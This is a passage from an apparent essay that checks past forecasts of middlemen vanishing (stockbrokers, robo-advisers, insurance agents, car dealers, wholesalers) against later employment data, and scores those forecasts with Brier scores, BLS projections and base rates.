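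Clients had several reasons to accept this. Steffens expected some to be too busy to manage their own money and others to want "sounding boards", according to American Banker's *Merrill's Internet Strategy Emphasizes the Personal*. Employers were also replacing traditional pensions with retirement accounts that workers had to invest themselves, so many more people had investment decisions to make. Advisers now also help with taxes, insurance and estates, which free trading did not make easier.

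The fee is also easy to overlook because the firm usually deducts it from the account. Over thirty years, $300,000 growing at 6 percent a year becomes about $1.72 million. A 1 percent annual fee reduces the growth rate to about 5 percent and the final sum to about $1.3 million, which is about a quarter less.

It is less clear that clients get better investments for the money. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero found that the Canadian advisers they studied traded too much, chased past returns and favoured expensive funds, in their own accounts as well as their clients'. *Money Doctors* (2015), by Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, offers a kinder explanation. In its model, people pay an adviser they trust because having one makes them less nervous about taking risks. A saver who would otherwise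 leave everything in the bank may end up richer with an expensive adviser and a portfolio of shares. If clients were never paying mainly for trades, that would explain why cheaper trades did not drive them away.

### Robo-advisers

The next forecasts were about financial advice. A robo-adviser is an online service that manages a portfolio by formula. Clients answer questions about their age, income, goals and how large a loss they could bear. The software uses the answers to choose a mix of funds, perhaps 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds, and buys them. If rising share prices push the mix to 66 percent shares, it sells some and buys bonds. Euromoney's *Fintech* put the usual price at 0.25 percent a year, against 1 percent for a human adviser, and quoted a banker who believed that younger Americans "would rather trust a robot than a financial adviser".

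The best-known forecast came from the consultancy A.T. Kearney in June 2015. KPMG (2016) reproduces its figures for the United States, which rise from $0.3 trillion in 2016 to $2.2 trillion in 2020. Other forecasters disagreed widely.

| Forecaster | Market | Assets forecast for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| BI Intelligence | World | About $8 trillion |
| A.T. Kearney | United States | $2.2 trillion |
| Cerulli Associates | United States | $489 billion |
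| MyPrivateBanking | World | $255 billion |

The $8 trillion figure comes from Kocianski's *The Robo-Advising Report* and is based on the assumption that robo-advisers would manage a tenth of all professionally managed assets. Cerulli's figure comes from InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015), and the lowest figure comes from FinanceFeeds' *Will robo-advisory firms survive sharing the market with big banks?*.

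At the end of 2020, Vanguard's service, the largest in the country, managed a little over $200 billion. Schwab's had about $60 billion, and the two leading start-ups, Betterment and Wealthfront, had about $50 billion between them. Smaller services might bring the American total to about $400 billion, less than a fifth of Kearney's forecast and not far below Cerulli's. MyPrivateBanking's worldwide forecast was too low, unless one excludes Vanguard's service because it also employed human advisers.

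Kearney had asked 4,000 consumers if they were willing to use such a service, according to Wealth Professional, and expected about half the money to come from traditional advisers. Saying yes to a survey is much easier than dismissing an adviser and moving one's savings, which can mean selling investments and paying tax on the gains. The forecast already looked too high in late 2015, when Cerulli counted only $18.7 billion in robo accounts. Kearney expected about sixteen times as much the following year.

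Cerulli was also right about which firms would do best. Its associate director, Tom O'Shea, expected most of the growth to come from large firms that already sold investments directly to the public, as Vanguard and Schwab did. Start-ups had to find customers from scratch, and attracting one could cost several times the $100 a year that a $40,000 account brings in at 0.25 percent. The Swiss bank UBS agreed to buy Wealthfront for $1.4 billion in January 2022, but they dropped the deal that September. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs gave up their automated services in 2024, and Goldman passed its accounts to Betterment. Wealthfront did go public in December 2025, but by then about half of its clients' money was in cash accounts instead of managed portfolios.

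Several of the surviving robo-advisers added human advisers. Vanguard charged 0.3 percent for a portfolio run largely by software, with an adviser available by telephone or video. Betterment introduced a plan with human advisers in 2017, and Schwab did the same in 2019 for a monthly subscription. According to FRED, the number of full-time advisers rose from 407,000 in 2015 to 444,000 in 2025. Robo-advisers probably did more to reach people whose savings were too small for a traditional adviser to accept than to take clients from advisers.

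### What finance costs as a whole

If computers made share trades free, they might have made finance in general much cheaper. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, tested this with American data going back to the nineteenth century. He added up everything that the finance industry earns in wages and profits, and divided it by the value of the assets it handles, such as loans, bonds, shares and deposits:

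unit cost = income of the finance industry ÷ assets handled.

*Has the U.S. Finance Industry Become Less Efficient?* (Philippon, 2012) found that the unit cost of finance, which is what the industry earns in a year as a share of the assets it handles, had stayed close to 2 percent for 130 years. It had risen over the last thirty of those years, as computers were spreading. An earlier version from 2011 suggested that a large increase in trading had cancelled out the savings from information technology.

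The size of the rise depends on how one accounts for riskier customers. A loan to a new restaurant takes more work per dollar than a loan to General Electric, so lending to more small firms and poorer households raises the unit cost even if lenders are no less efficient. Philippon allowed for this, and in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2015, he estimated the cost at 1.5 to 2 percent, with no clear long-run trend. That claim is weaker than the one in his title, but it is still remarkable that a century of telephones and computers did not lower the cost.

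His measure covers mortgages, business loans and deposits as well as investments, so it cannot show how the cost of using a stockbroker changed. Kenneth French looked at shares alone in *The Cost of Active Investing* (2008) and estimated that Americans spent an average of 0.67 percent of the stock market's value each year between 1980 and 2006 on trying to beat it. Commissions and fund fees fell steeply in that period, but investors traded far more and moved money into costly hedge funds, so the total hardly changed.

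Since then many investors have switched to index funds, which hold the whole market. The research firm Morningstar found that the average fund investor paid 0.34 percent a year in fund fees in 2024, less than half the rate of twenty years earlier. A client who holds those funds through a traditional adviser still pays the adviser's 1 percent fee on top.

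## What happened to insurance agents, wholesalers and car dealers

The United States has about a third more insurance agents than it had in 2000 and slightly more jobs in wholesaling. It has lost about a quarter of its car dealerships, but dealers employ roughly as many people as they did then. Forecasters expected computer networks to shrink all three trades.

### The insurance forecasts

In September 2000, Forrester analyst Todd Eyler expected the sale of insurance through agents to die off gradually, according to CNNMoney's *Insurers slow to join Web* (2000). He thought car insurance suited the web because it was a standard product with widely varying prices. Forrester predicted that Americans would buy $11.8 billion of it online in 2004, up from $500 million in 1999. That would have been only 7 or 8 percent of all car insurance, so agents could have kept most of their business even if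 Forrester was right. The 1999 figure was also doubtful, because Insurance-Canada.ca's *KPMG Analysis* includes a Forrester estimate of $150 million for car policies that year.

Other forecasters also gave numbers and dates. The research firm Conning asked life insurers what they expected, and News Direct (2000) reprinted the results. IDC's forecast comes from Insurance Journal's *IDC Forecasts Online Insurance Shopping Will Be Next Area of Internet Expansion* (2000), and Celent's comes from Sarti's *Revolution or Evolution* (2002).

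| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life insurers (median answer) | 1998 | 10 percent of consumers will buy life insurance online | 2003 |
| IDC | 2000 | The internet will influence 37 percent of personal property and casualty premiums | 2004 |
| Celent | 2002 | Online shoppers will account for 37 percent of personal premiums | 2005 |

Property and casualty insurance covers cars, houses and legal liability. IDC's "influence" could include reading a web page and then calling an agent. Celent valued its 37 percent at $200 billion, roughly the size of the entire American market for car and home insurance.

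How well the life insurers' forecast held up depends on whether one counts policies or premiums. InsuranceNewsNet's *One in Five U.S. Life Insurance Policies Sold Through Direct Marketing* (2010) reports that customers bought more than 20 percent of policies directly in 2008, but these brought in only about 5 percent of premiums. Those figures include sales by post and telephone. People were evidently willing to buy small policies without an agent, but seldom large ones.

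A speaker quoted in Insurance Journal's *Independent Agents Have Beaten the Internet; Now Face Opportunities in Exchanges* (2005) counted 84 online services in 1999 that were designed to cut out the independent agent, backed by a total of more than $1 billion in venture capital. He told his audience of agents that the effort had failed. According to PropertyCasualty360's *The Pendulum Swings Back* (2002), people looked at comparison sites such as InsWeb but then bought from an agent or directly from an insurer.

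State Farm and Allstate, two large insurers, relied on agents to find customers, and a website that competed with those agents might have driven the agents to rival companies. State Farm declined to renew its contract with InsWeb, and people in the industry told CNNMoney that it did so to protect its agents. By November 2000, some of the online firms were courting agents. InsureZone, for example, had put licensed agents in its customer service unit, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Dot-Coms Shift Increasingly Toward the Agent* (2000).

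Ted Devine of the consultancy McKinsey made a less dramatic forecast that proved more accurate. According to Mazier (2002), in *Internet Sale Forecast*, he expected online sales to grow slowly and steadily, as call-centre sales had.

### Cheaper life insurance

The web lowered the price of one kind of insurance, term life, which pays out if the customer dies within a fixed period. Brown and Goolsbee (2000) studied this market in *Does the Internet Make Markets More Competitive?* From 1996, comparison sites let people enter their age, sex and medical details and within seconds see dozens of quotes that previously only brokers had.

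Brown and Goolsbee used yearly surveys of life insurance sales from 1992 to 1997. These surveys didn't record whether buyers used the internet, so the economists used a Forrester survey of almost 100,000 people to estimate what share of each group, such as people of a certain age in Florida, was online each year. They compared the prices of nearly 11,000 term policies, controlling for the buyer's age, sex, smoking, occupation and state, the size of the policy, and interest rates. If the comparison sites were lowering prices, prices should have fallen fastest in the groups that were going online fastest, and only after the sites opened.

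Prices followed that pattern. Identical term policies cost about 27 percent less in 1997 than in 1992. Prices fell 32 percent in the three states with the most internet users and 13 percent in four states with the fewest. Whole life insurance, which combines cover with savings, is a useful comparison because the sites did not list it. Its price fell as much as that of term insurance until 1995, then stopped falling. Rising internet use had no effect on term prices before 1996, and changes in death rates did not explain the result.

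In a 2002 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Brown and Goolsbee concluded that the internet had lowered term life prices by 8 to 15 percent, or $64 to $120 a year on a policy that had cost $800. They estimated that new customers gained $115 million to $215 million a year. The study's main weakness is that the survey data did not include the insurers' names, so some customers may have saved money by choosing worse companies.

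The comparison sites rarely sold policies themselves. Customers still had to take a blood test and buy from someone offline, and Brown and Goolsbee expected the savings to come out of insurers' profits. Agents stayed in business even though the web cut the price of term insurance by a tenth. A forecaster who had foreseen that price cut could easily have predicted, wrongly, that agents would disappear.

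### Counting insurance agents

Household survey data on FRED show 324,000 full-time insurance agents in 2000 and 459,000 in 2025, a rise of 42 percent. The 2000 figure may have been unusually low, since the next year's was 353,000. The average for the last three years was 31 percent higher than the average for the first three, still well above the growth in total employment. Nearly all the increase came before 2018.

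The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Insurance Sales Agents* gives 572,600 jobs in 2025, including part-time agents and the 12 percent who are self-employed. The bureau projects 3 percent growth by 2035. It accepts that buying online reduces demand for agents but expects many customers to lack the time or knowledge to choose a policy alone.

Friedman (2019), of the consultancy Deloitte, reported that employment at insurance agencies and brokerages had also risen, by 26 percent in a decade, from 653,000. That count covers all staff, including clerks and managers.

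Life insurance is an exception. ThinkAdvisor's *Can We Captivate Our Independent Agent Distribution* (2012) says the number of licensed life and annuity agents had been falling since 1975, for a net loss of more than 80,000. That decline began twenty years before the web. Only 16 percent of newly contracted agents remained after four years, so insurers had trouble keeping agents whether or not customers wanted them. The growth must have come from other kinds of insurance, probably including health cover for older people.

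Agents earned an average commission of 8 percent on car insurance, the simplest product, in 2024, compared with 11.5 percent on all property and casualty insurance, according to Insurance Journal's *Independent Agencies’ Market Share Shows Small Decline* (2025). In 2000 the head of Esurance, an online insurer, said agents received 15 percent of the first year's premium and 10 percent after that. He was competing with agents and may have picked a high figure, but rates have probably fallen. Premiums have risen a great deal, so agents do not necessarily earn less.

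### The forecast returns

In 2010 Robert Hartwig, an economist who ran an industry body called the Insurance Information Institute, said the forecast that agents would disappear was "one of the worst predictions of the last decade" (Insurance Financial Advisor's *Hartwig* (2010)). In 2013 McKinsey again predicted that there would be fewer agents.

McKinsey's *Agents of the Future* reported that insurers selling directly had raised their share of car premiums from 20 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2011. Software could now judge how risky a driver was, which had been part of the local agent's job. McKinsey said the number of agents had fallen by about 10 percent since 1995 and would probably fall further, but that local agents were "not in danger of extinction". Insurance Journal's *Why McKinsey’s Prediction of Demise of Independent Agents Is ‘Dead Wrong’* (2013) opened by saying that many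 agents would be out of business within five to ten years, and only later mentioned that McKinsey expected the rest to be stronger.

Bob Rusbuldt, head of the independent agents' trade association, replied that such predictions appeared every eight to ten years. The number of independent agencies had risen from 37,500 in 2010 to 38,500 in 2012, despite mergers. He thought McKinsey should have separated independent agents, who sell policies from several companies, from agents tied to one insurer, who might indeed be in trouble.

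The later figures support Rusbuldt. Independent agents placed 29 percent of car premiums in 2011 and 32 percent in 2024. They placed 62 percent of all property and casualty premiums in 2025, the same as their five-year average (McPherson Spears, 2026, *Big ‘I’ Releases 2026 Market Share Report*). The number of full-time agents of all kinds rose from 431,000 in 2013 to 459,000 in 2025. McKinsey's 10 percent decline since 1995 is hard to reconcile with the household survey, unless McKinsey was counting a narrower group.

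Falchuk (2026) distinguishes agents' share of sales from the number of people needed to make them. If software does more of the work, agencies could keep every customer with far fewer staff. In the first 25 years of online insurance, however, agencies kept their customers and added staff.

### Car insurance in Britain

British drivers switched to buying insurance online much faster. By 2009 they bought more than half of their car policies online, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Rise of U.K. Insurance Aggregators Suggests Change Is Ahead for U.S. Insurers* (2011). Many had already stopped using brokers. Peter Wood's Direct Line had sold policies by telephone under the slogan "cut out the middle man", according to Insurance Times' *Aggregators and brokers fight it out in a battle for the customer*.

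A new kind of middleman then took much of the business. Confused.com, which opened in 2002, and its rivals ask a driver about 100 questions and send the answers to as many as 150 brands. Each brand calculates a price, and the site ranks the prices. The consultancy Willis Towers Watson (2018) called these sites "shop windows, not brokers" because they give no advice. Drivers could fill in the forms online because the questions had definite answers, although a British broker named McCarthy had told Insurance Times that motor forms were too detailed for the internet.

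Price comparison sites' share of motor insurance sales depends on the measure. The Competition Commission's working paper *Background to private motor insurance (insurers, brokers and price comparison websites)* (2013) found that the sites brought in 24 percent of new business by value at the ten largest insurers in 2011–12, compared with 31 percent for brokers and 37 percent for direct sales. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, estimated in *Price comparison websites in the general insurance sector* that the sites sold a third of the 26.6 million motor policies written in 2013.

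More recently, the comparison sites' trade body told Parliament that the sites accounted for 55 to 60 percent of new motor premiums and 27 percent of home insurance purchases (Digital Comparison Association's *Written Evidence (CIM0037)*). A footnote in the evidence gives 33.7 percent for motor purchases. The higher figure may leave out people who renew with the same company.

Price comparison sites pushed insurance prices down. Alasdair Smith, who led an official investigation of the market, said they had made insurers "compete more intensely", according to Insurance Journal's *U.K. Regulators Ban Insurer Deals on Price Comparison Websites* (2014). His investigation also found that some sites' contracts forbade insurers to charge less elsewhere, and the regulator banned those clauses.

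Drivers pay nothing directly to use price comparison sites, which charge insurers instead. The motoring organisation AA said in Actuarial Post's *Comment on CMA report into price comparison websites* that insurers were paying more than £50 for each car policy sold through a site. Compare the Market alone had revenue of £563.7 million in the year to June 2024, according to City AM. The sites need few staff, with three of the largest employing a little over 1,000 people between them.

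Brokers can also sell through comparison sites. The FCA's *The UK Market for Premium Finance* (2025) describes sales in which the insurer pays a broker commission and the broker pays the comparison site for finding the customer. In these sales the driver buys through two intermediaries, even if he thinks he has avoided them.

Car insurance is simple enough to sell through comparison sites because the law requires it and insurers price it from a short list of facts. These sites never became as important in the United States as in Britain, even though American car insurance is also fairly simple. The big American insurers had agents to protect, whereas several British insurers already sold directly to customers, and one of them, Admiral, owned the comparison site Confused.com.

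### Wholesalers and freight brokers

In Benjamin and Wigand's shirt example, the wholesaler was the first middleman to disappear, and Steven Levy and his co-authors had thought whole industries might vanish from distribution. Around 1999, investors backed a more specific idea, the business-to-business exchange. A factory that needed ten tonnes of plastic could post its order on the exchange's website for suppliers to bid on, and the exchange would take a small fee.

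The research firm Gartner predicted in early 2000 that companies would do $7.3 trillion of trade with each other online in 2004. Forrester (2000) expected up to 1,000 online markets to appear in the European Union and handle 6 percent of trade between businesses by 2005.

Most of the exchanges closed or changed their business within a few years. In early 2000, investors valued Chemdex, which sold laboratory supplies, at billions of dollars. That December, its parent company announced that it would shut Chemdex down. General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler set up Covisint the same year to handle their purchases of car parts. The carmakers sold its auction business at the end of 2003 and the rest to a software company soon afterwards.

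Suppliers had little reason to join online exchanges that made them bid against each other. Buyers often cared more about quality and punctual delivery than about saving another 2 percent. The exchanges also didn't provide the nearby stock, returns and month's credit that a customer such as a plumber expects from a wholesaler. Wholesalers could keep providing these and put their own catalogues online, as the industrial supplier Grainger did.

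American wholesalers' sales rose from about $2.8 trillion in 2000 to about $8 trillion in 2024, an increase of more than half after inflation. Employment rose only from about 5.9 million to 6.1 million, so each worker now handles far more goods. The number of wholesale premises fell by roughly a tenth between 1997 and 2017, partly because large firms bought small ones. Wholesalers' gross margin has stayed at around a fifth of sales, so there is little sign that the web pushed down their prices.

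A freight broker finds a truck for a company with goods to move and keeps the difference between what the company pays and what the trucker gets. Convoy, founded in Seattle in 2015, tried something similar to an exchange for freight, using software to offer loads to truckers and set the price. Investors valued it at $3.8 billion in 2022. Freight rates then fell steeply as the pandemic boom ended, and Convoy closed in October 2023.

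The slump also hurt older brokers, so Convoy's failure does not prove that software can't do brokers' work. Convoy's technology now belongs to DAT, which runs an online marketplace for freight brokers. The industry that arranges freight employed more people when Convoy closed than when it opened.

### Car dealers

Brown and Duguid listed car salespeople among the unpopular trades that writers liked to see doomed. In a January 1995 passage that Elon University logged, Clifford Stoll granted that technical people might enjoy a world without "salesdroids". But he thought someone buying a Toyota Camry would still want to deal with a person, because trust mattered.

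By 2000 about half of new-car buyers were visiting independent car websites before they bought. Autobytel, the leading site for finding a dealer, passed the buyer's request to a local dealer, who replied with a price. It did not sell cars itself. Only about one dealer in five had a contract with such a referral service, according to Postrel's *How Much Is That Civic Online*.

Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso (2001), in *Internet Car Retailing*, found that customers of an online service in California paid about 2 percent less than other buyers, or $450 on an average car. A quarter of the saving came from sending them to dealers that were already cheaper. The rest came from better information, the service's bargaining on their behalf and lower selling costs.

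Dealers made about $300 less on each online sale. But online customers took less work, and some would otherwise have bought elsewhere, so Scott Morton and colleagues thought the dealers who took part were probably better off.

*Cowboys or Cowards*, a second study by Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, used data from Autobytel to test whether online shoppers paid less simply because they were better at finding bargains. Autobytel users paid 1.2 percent less on average, but the saving rose to about 2.2 percent after the economists accounted for the kind of people who used the service. This suggests that many of them would have paid more than average in a showroom. In further work, Scott Morton and colleagues found that black and Hispanic buyers who used Autobytel paid nearly the same as white buyers, and gained the most from avoiding face-to-face bargaining.

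Carmakers could not easily sell to the public themselves, because state franchise laws generally forbid a manufacturer with franchised dealers to compete with those dealers. Dealers had won many of these laws by the 1950s, after complaining that carmakers forced unwanted cars on them and could ruin a dealer who had paid for a showroom. In *Economic Effects of State Bans on Direct Manufacturer Sales to Car Buyers* (2009), Gerald Bodisch, an economist at the Justice Department, cited an estimate that building cars to order and selling them directly could save 8.6 percent, or about $2,200 a car. Most of the saving would come from making the cars people wanted and holding fewer in stock, and only a little from the dealer's commission.

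Tesla had no franchised dealers, so it sold its cars online and through its own shops, and fought the dealers' associations state by state. In Texas, where it has its headquarters, its showrooms still cannot take orders, so customers have to buy online. Tesla now sells about 4 percent of new cars in the United States. Even Tesla has found shops useful. In February 2019 it said it would close many of them and rely on its website, but less than two weeks later it decided to keep a good number open.

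The National Automobile Dealers Association counted about 22,000 new-car dealerships in 2000 and just under 17,000 in 2024. The number had been falling for decades before the web. More than half of the drop since 2000 came in the few years around 2009, when sales collapsed and General Motors and Chrysler each used bankruptcy to drop hundreds of dealers. Dealerships still employed about 1.1 million people in both 2000 and 2024, even though they sold fewer new cars in 2024. The average dealership has become larger, and much of its profit comes from repairs, used cars and loans, which were little affected when finding a new car became easier.

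## Scoring the forecasts

Forecasts that middlemen would disappear mostly concerned six trades. One has clearly shrunk since 2000, another has shrunk or grown depending on the survey, and the other four employ about as many people as they did then, or more.

### Six trades in one table

The table starts in 2000, the year Pinto wrote that several of these businesses were disappearing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just adopted a new classification of occupations, and Hecker (2001), in *Occupational employment projections to 2010*, warned against comparing the new categories with the old ones. Figures for travel, real estate and insurance agents come from the bureau's projections tables, which include the self-employed. Figures for stockbrokers come from the household survey. The last two rows cover everyone who works in the trade.

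Total employment grew by about 17 percent over the period, from 145.6 million jobs to about 170 million. A trade whose headcount stayed the same therefore lost about 14 percent of its share of all jobs. The verdicts use the lenient reading, under which a forecast of disappearance counts as correct if headcount falls by at least a third.

| Trade | Forecast | 2000 | About 2010 | Latest | Change | Change in share of all jobs | Verdict |
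|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | Disappear | 135,000 | 82,800 | 61,500 (2025) | −54% | −61% | Right |
| Stockbrokers | Disappear | 315,000 | 307,000 (2007) | 156,000 (2025) | −50% | −58% | Right in this survey |
| Real estate agents | Disappear, or decline significantly | 432,000 | 466,000 | 532,200 (2024) | +23% | +5% | Wrong |
| Insurance agents | Eliminated | 378,000 | 411,500 | 572,600 (2025) | +51% | +30% | Wrong |
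| Wholesalers | Makers sell direct | 5.9 million | 5.4 million | 6.1 million (2024) | +3% | −11% | Wrong |
| Car dealers | Makers sell direct | 1.1 million | 0.9 million | 1.1 million (2024) | About 0 | −14% | Wrong |

The stockbrokers' verdict is the least secure, because the employer survey shows a rise and many brokers now call themselves financial advisers.

The results also depend on how large a fall counts and when one checks.

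| Test | Trades that met it after about ten years | Trades that met it after about 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Lost half its jobs | None | Travel agents, stockbrokers |
| Lost any jobs | Travel agents, stockbrokers, wholesalers, car dealers | Travel agents, stockbrokers |
| Lost some of its share of all jobs | The same four | The same four |

If any fall in jobs counts, the forecasters were right about four of the six trades in 2010, when the country was just coming out of a deep recession, but wholesalers and car dealers later regained the jobs they had lost. If only a fall by half counts, the forecasters were right about none of the trades in 2010 and two in 2025.

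Even the travel agents' result is close to the threshold of a 50 percent fall. The number of jobs in travel agencies fell by exactly half between 2000 and 2010, but in 2025 it was only 49 percent below its 2000 level. The number of travel agents themselves had not halved by 2010 but had by 2025.

### The Brier score

A verdict of right or wrong treats a cautious forecaster and a reckless one alike. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, takes their confidence into account:

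score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an occupation survives, a forecast that gave it a 90 percent chance of disappearing scores 0.81 and a 10 percent forecast scores 0.01. If it disappears, those two scores are swapped. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way, so a forecaster who averages more than 0.25 would have done better to say 50 percent every time.

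Squaring the difference also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance. If she reports 70 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100 percent, she can expect a worse score of 0.30.

The old forecasters expressed their confidence in words rather than numbers, so scoring them requires guessing what probability they had in mind. The next table assumes 95 percent for a flat statement, 90 percent for "surely" and 40 percent for "may". Every forecast except Dubner and Levitt's is scored on whether there was a fall of at least a third within twenty years. Theirs is scored on whether most full-fee agents lost their place, as they predicted.

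| Forecast | Assumed probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press (1994), travel agencies | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| Press (1994), real estate agents | 40% | No | 0.16 |
| Tapscott (1997), insurance agents | 95% | No | 0.90 |
| Pinto (2000), travel agents | 95% | Yes | 0.00 |
| Pinto (2000), stockbrokers | 95% | Yes in the household survey, no in the employer survey | 0.00 or 0.90 |
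| Pinto (2000), real estate agents | 95% | No | 0.90 |
| Dubner and Levitt (2006), full-fee real estate agents | 90% | No | 0.81 |

Pinto averages 0.30 with the household survey and 0.60 with the employer survey. A sceptic who was equally sure that none of the three trades would shrink by a third, as Paul Saffo sounded at the time, would average 0.60 with the household survey and 0.30 with the employer survey. Which of them was the better forecaster therefore depends on the survey used for stockbrokers. If "disappearing" meant that almost nobody would be left, Pinto scores 0.90 on all three trades.

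Press's average score is 0.26, and assigning "may" a different probability hardly improves it. At 60 percent the average is still 0.26, and at 5 percent it is 0.45. He used the same word for both trades but was right about only one, so no single probability can bring his average below 0.25. He could have done better only by saying which trade was in more danger.

### A forecast that gave numbers

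In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) ranked 702 American occupations by their estimated "probability of computerisation". They put 47 percent of employment in the high-risk group, where the probability was above 70 percent.

Machine-learning experts first judged whether computers could do all the work of 70 occupations. Each occupation had ratings in O*NET, a federal database, for nine features that seemed hard to automate, such as negotiation, persuasion and manual dexterity. A statistical model learned how these ratings related to the experts' answers, then used the ratings to estimate the probability that each occupation could be automated, including those the experts hadn't judged.

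Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the 70 occupations and checking it against the rest. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The model could therefore reproduce the experts' opinions, but the test didn't measure whether those opinions were right. The experts had judged only one of the seven occupations below, loan officers, and the other six figures came from the model.

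The table compares those probabilities with jobs since 2010, the year of the employment figures that Frey and Osborne used.

| Occupation | Probability | Jobs in 2010 | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | 98% | 289,000 | About 300,000 | Small rise |
| Real estate brokers | 97% | 466,000, including sales agents | 532,200 | +14% |
| Real estate sales agents | 86% | Included above | Included above | +14% |
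| Insurance sales agents | 92% | 411,500 | 572,600 | +39% |
| Personal financial advisers | 58% | 207,000 | 299,400 | +45% |
| Travel agents | 9.9% | 82,800 | 61,500 | −26% |
| Securities sales agents | 1.6% | 312,000 | Surveys disagree | Up among employers, down among households |

The ranking is nearly reversed, since the only occupations with evidence of a decline are the two with the lowest probabilities. Travel agents may have looked safe in 2013 because websites had already taken over much of their ticketing, so O*NET described the work that was left.

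If each probability is taken as the chance that an occupation would have lost half its jobs by now, the seven forecasts have an average score of 0.55, far worse than even odds for every occupation would have scored. The probabilities add up to about 4.4 occupations losing half their jobs, but none has done so since 2010. If each is instead taken as the chance of any fall in jobs, the average score is 0.80 using the household survey's figure for securities agents and 0.66 using the employer survey's.

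But Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers could do, and made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". They left out wages, regulation, public resistance and the possibility that people would use the time saved for other tasks. When other writers treated the 47 percent as a forecast, Osborne and Frey (2018) replied in *Automation and the future of work*: "Our study wasn't even a prediction." They pointed out that more than 40 percent of Americans worked in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2 percent now. A similar estimate made in 1900 would have looked alarming but proved reasonable, though only after decades.

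That defence is fair, but their wording encouraged the other reading. In the 2013 paper, they suggested a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two" and wrote that occupations with high probabilities were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Creative PEC's *Creativity vs. Robots* (2024), which both men co-wrote and which was first published in 2015, gives a horizon of 10 to 20 years. Frey later told the New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

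Other people dropped the remaining qualifications. CIO Dive reported that real estate brokers and loan officers had a more than 97 percent chance of being completely automated within ten years, and attributed the prediction to Frey. ITIF's *Oops* (2022) said the paper estimated that technology would probably eliminate 47 percent of American jobs in twenty years. The forecast has already failed if the deadline was ten years, but it runs until 2033 if the deadline was twenty.

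The average score could still change a lot by 2033. It would drop from 0.55 to 0.05 if real estate, insurance and loan jobs all halved by then and jobs in the other three occupations did not.

The estimates also depended heavily on the model. Researchers at the University of Mannheim and the OECD started from the same experts' judgments but used data on individual workers. The Mannheim researchers put the share of jobs at high risk at 9 percent, and the OECD researchers put it at 14 percent. Osborne and Frey objected that the Mannheim model made an accountant's job look safer if the accountant earned more, and that the OECD had not published enough data to explain the gap.

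### A plain benchmark

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment in hundreds of occupations every year, mostly by extending trends in each industry and in the mix of jobs within it. The projections don't include probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score, but they show what a careful forecaster without a bold theory would have expected. The table compares the bureau's projections for 2010, which Hecker published in November 2001, with its later count for that year.

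| Occupation | Projected change, 2000–10 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | +3% | −39% |
| Securities sales agents | +22% | −15% |
| Insurance sales agents | +3% | +9% |
| Real estate brokers and agents | +10% | +8% |
| Loan officers | +5% | +23% |
| Personal financial advisers | +34% | +120% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast was nearly exact for real estate but badly wrong for travel agents, the reverse of the bolder forecasters' results. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* counted 104,550 travel agents on payrolls, 16 percent fewer than in 2000. Hecker expected electronic business to hold back sales jobs in general, but he thought the losses would fall mainly on clerks, with 20 percent fewer order clerks and 28 percent fewer loan clerks, and that the number of agents and brokers would grow.

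Part of the error came from the recession, which Hecker could not have foreseen. He expected 167.8 million jobs in 2010, and there were about 143 million. Even so, predicting no change in any of these occupations would have been about as accurate. The bureau's average error was 32 percentage points, against 36 for no change. Without financial advisers, whose definition the bureau later widened, the bureau's average error was 21 points, against 19 for no change.

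The Bureau of Labor Statistics' second forecast for travel agents was not much better than its first. In 2010 it expected their number to grow by 10 percent by 2020, but the number was 26 percent lower in 2025. The bureau's forecasts for insurance agents were too low. It projected 10 percent growth between 2018 and 2028, but the occupation had already grown by 20 percent by 2025.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a somewhat better record across all occupations. Its *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 found that the bureau had correctly projected growth or decline for 86 percent of occupational groups, up from 77 percent in the evaluation for 2012–22. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew between 2014 and 2024, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 82 percent of them.

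In a harder test, the evaluation also compares the bureau's projections with a simple rule that every occupation will keep its share of total employment. The bureau came closer for 475 detailed occupations and the rule for 345. The bureau's total error was only about 7 percent smaller than the rule's, and about 8 percent smaller for sales occupations as a group.

Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, looked back over fifty years and found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. Veneri (1997) found that the bureau's projections for 1995 got the direction right for all nine major occupational groups but were too conservative. Broad groups are easier to forecast than single occupations because a mistake about travel agents barely affects the total for a sales category of more than 15 million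 people.

The travel experts in McCubbrey's panel correctly predicted that agencies would close. Their forecast of the number of agency firms in 2002 was off by 3 percent, while a forecast of no change since 1997 would have been off by 38 percent. But the panel was less accurate than the no-change forecast at predicting how many firms there would be in each of seven size groups. Its errors across the groups add up to 9,135 firms, compared with 6,475 for the no-change forecast.

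### A base rate from six cases

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the predicted event happened. If k trades out of n lost half their jobs, the obvious estimate is k/n, but with few cases this can give absurd answers. None of the six had halved by about 2010, and 0/6 would imply that such a thing could never happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a better estimate:

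base rate = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

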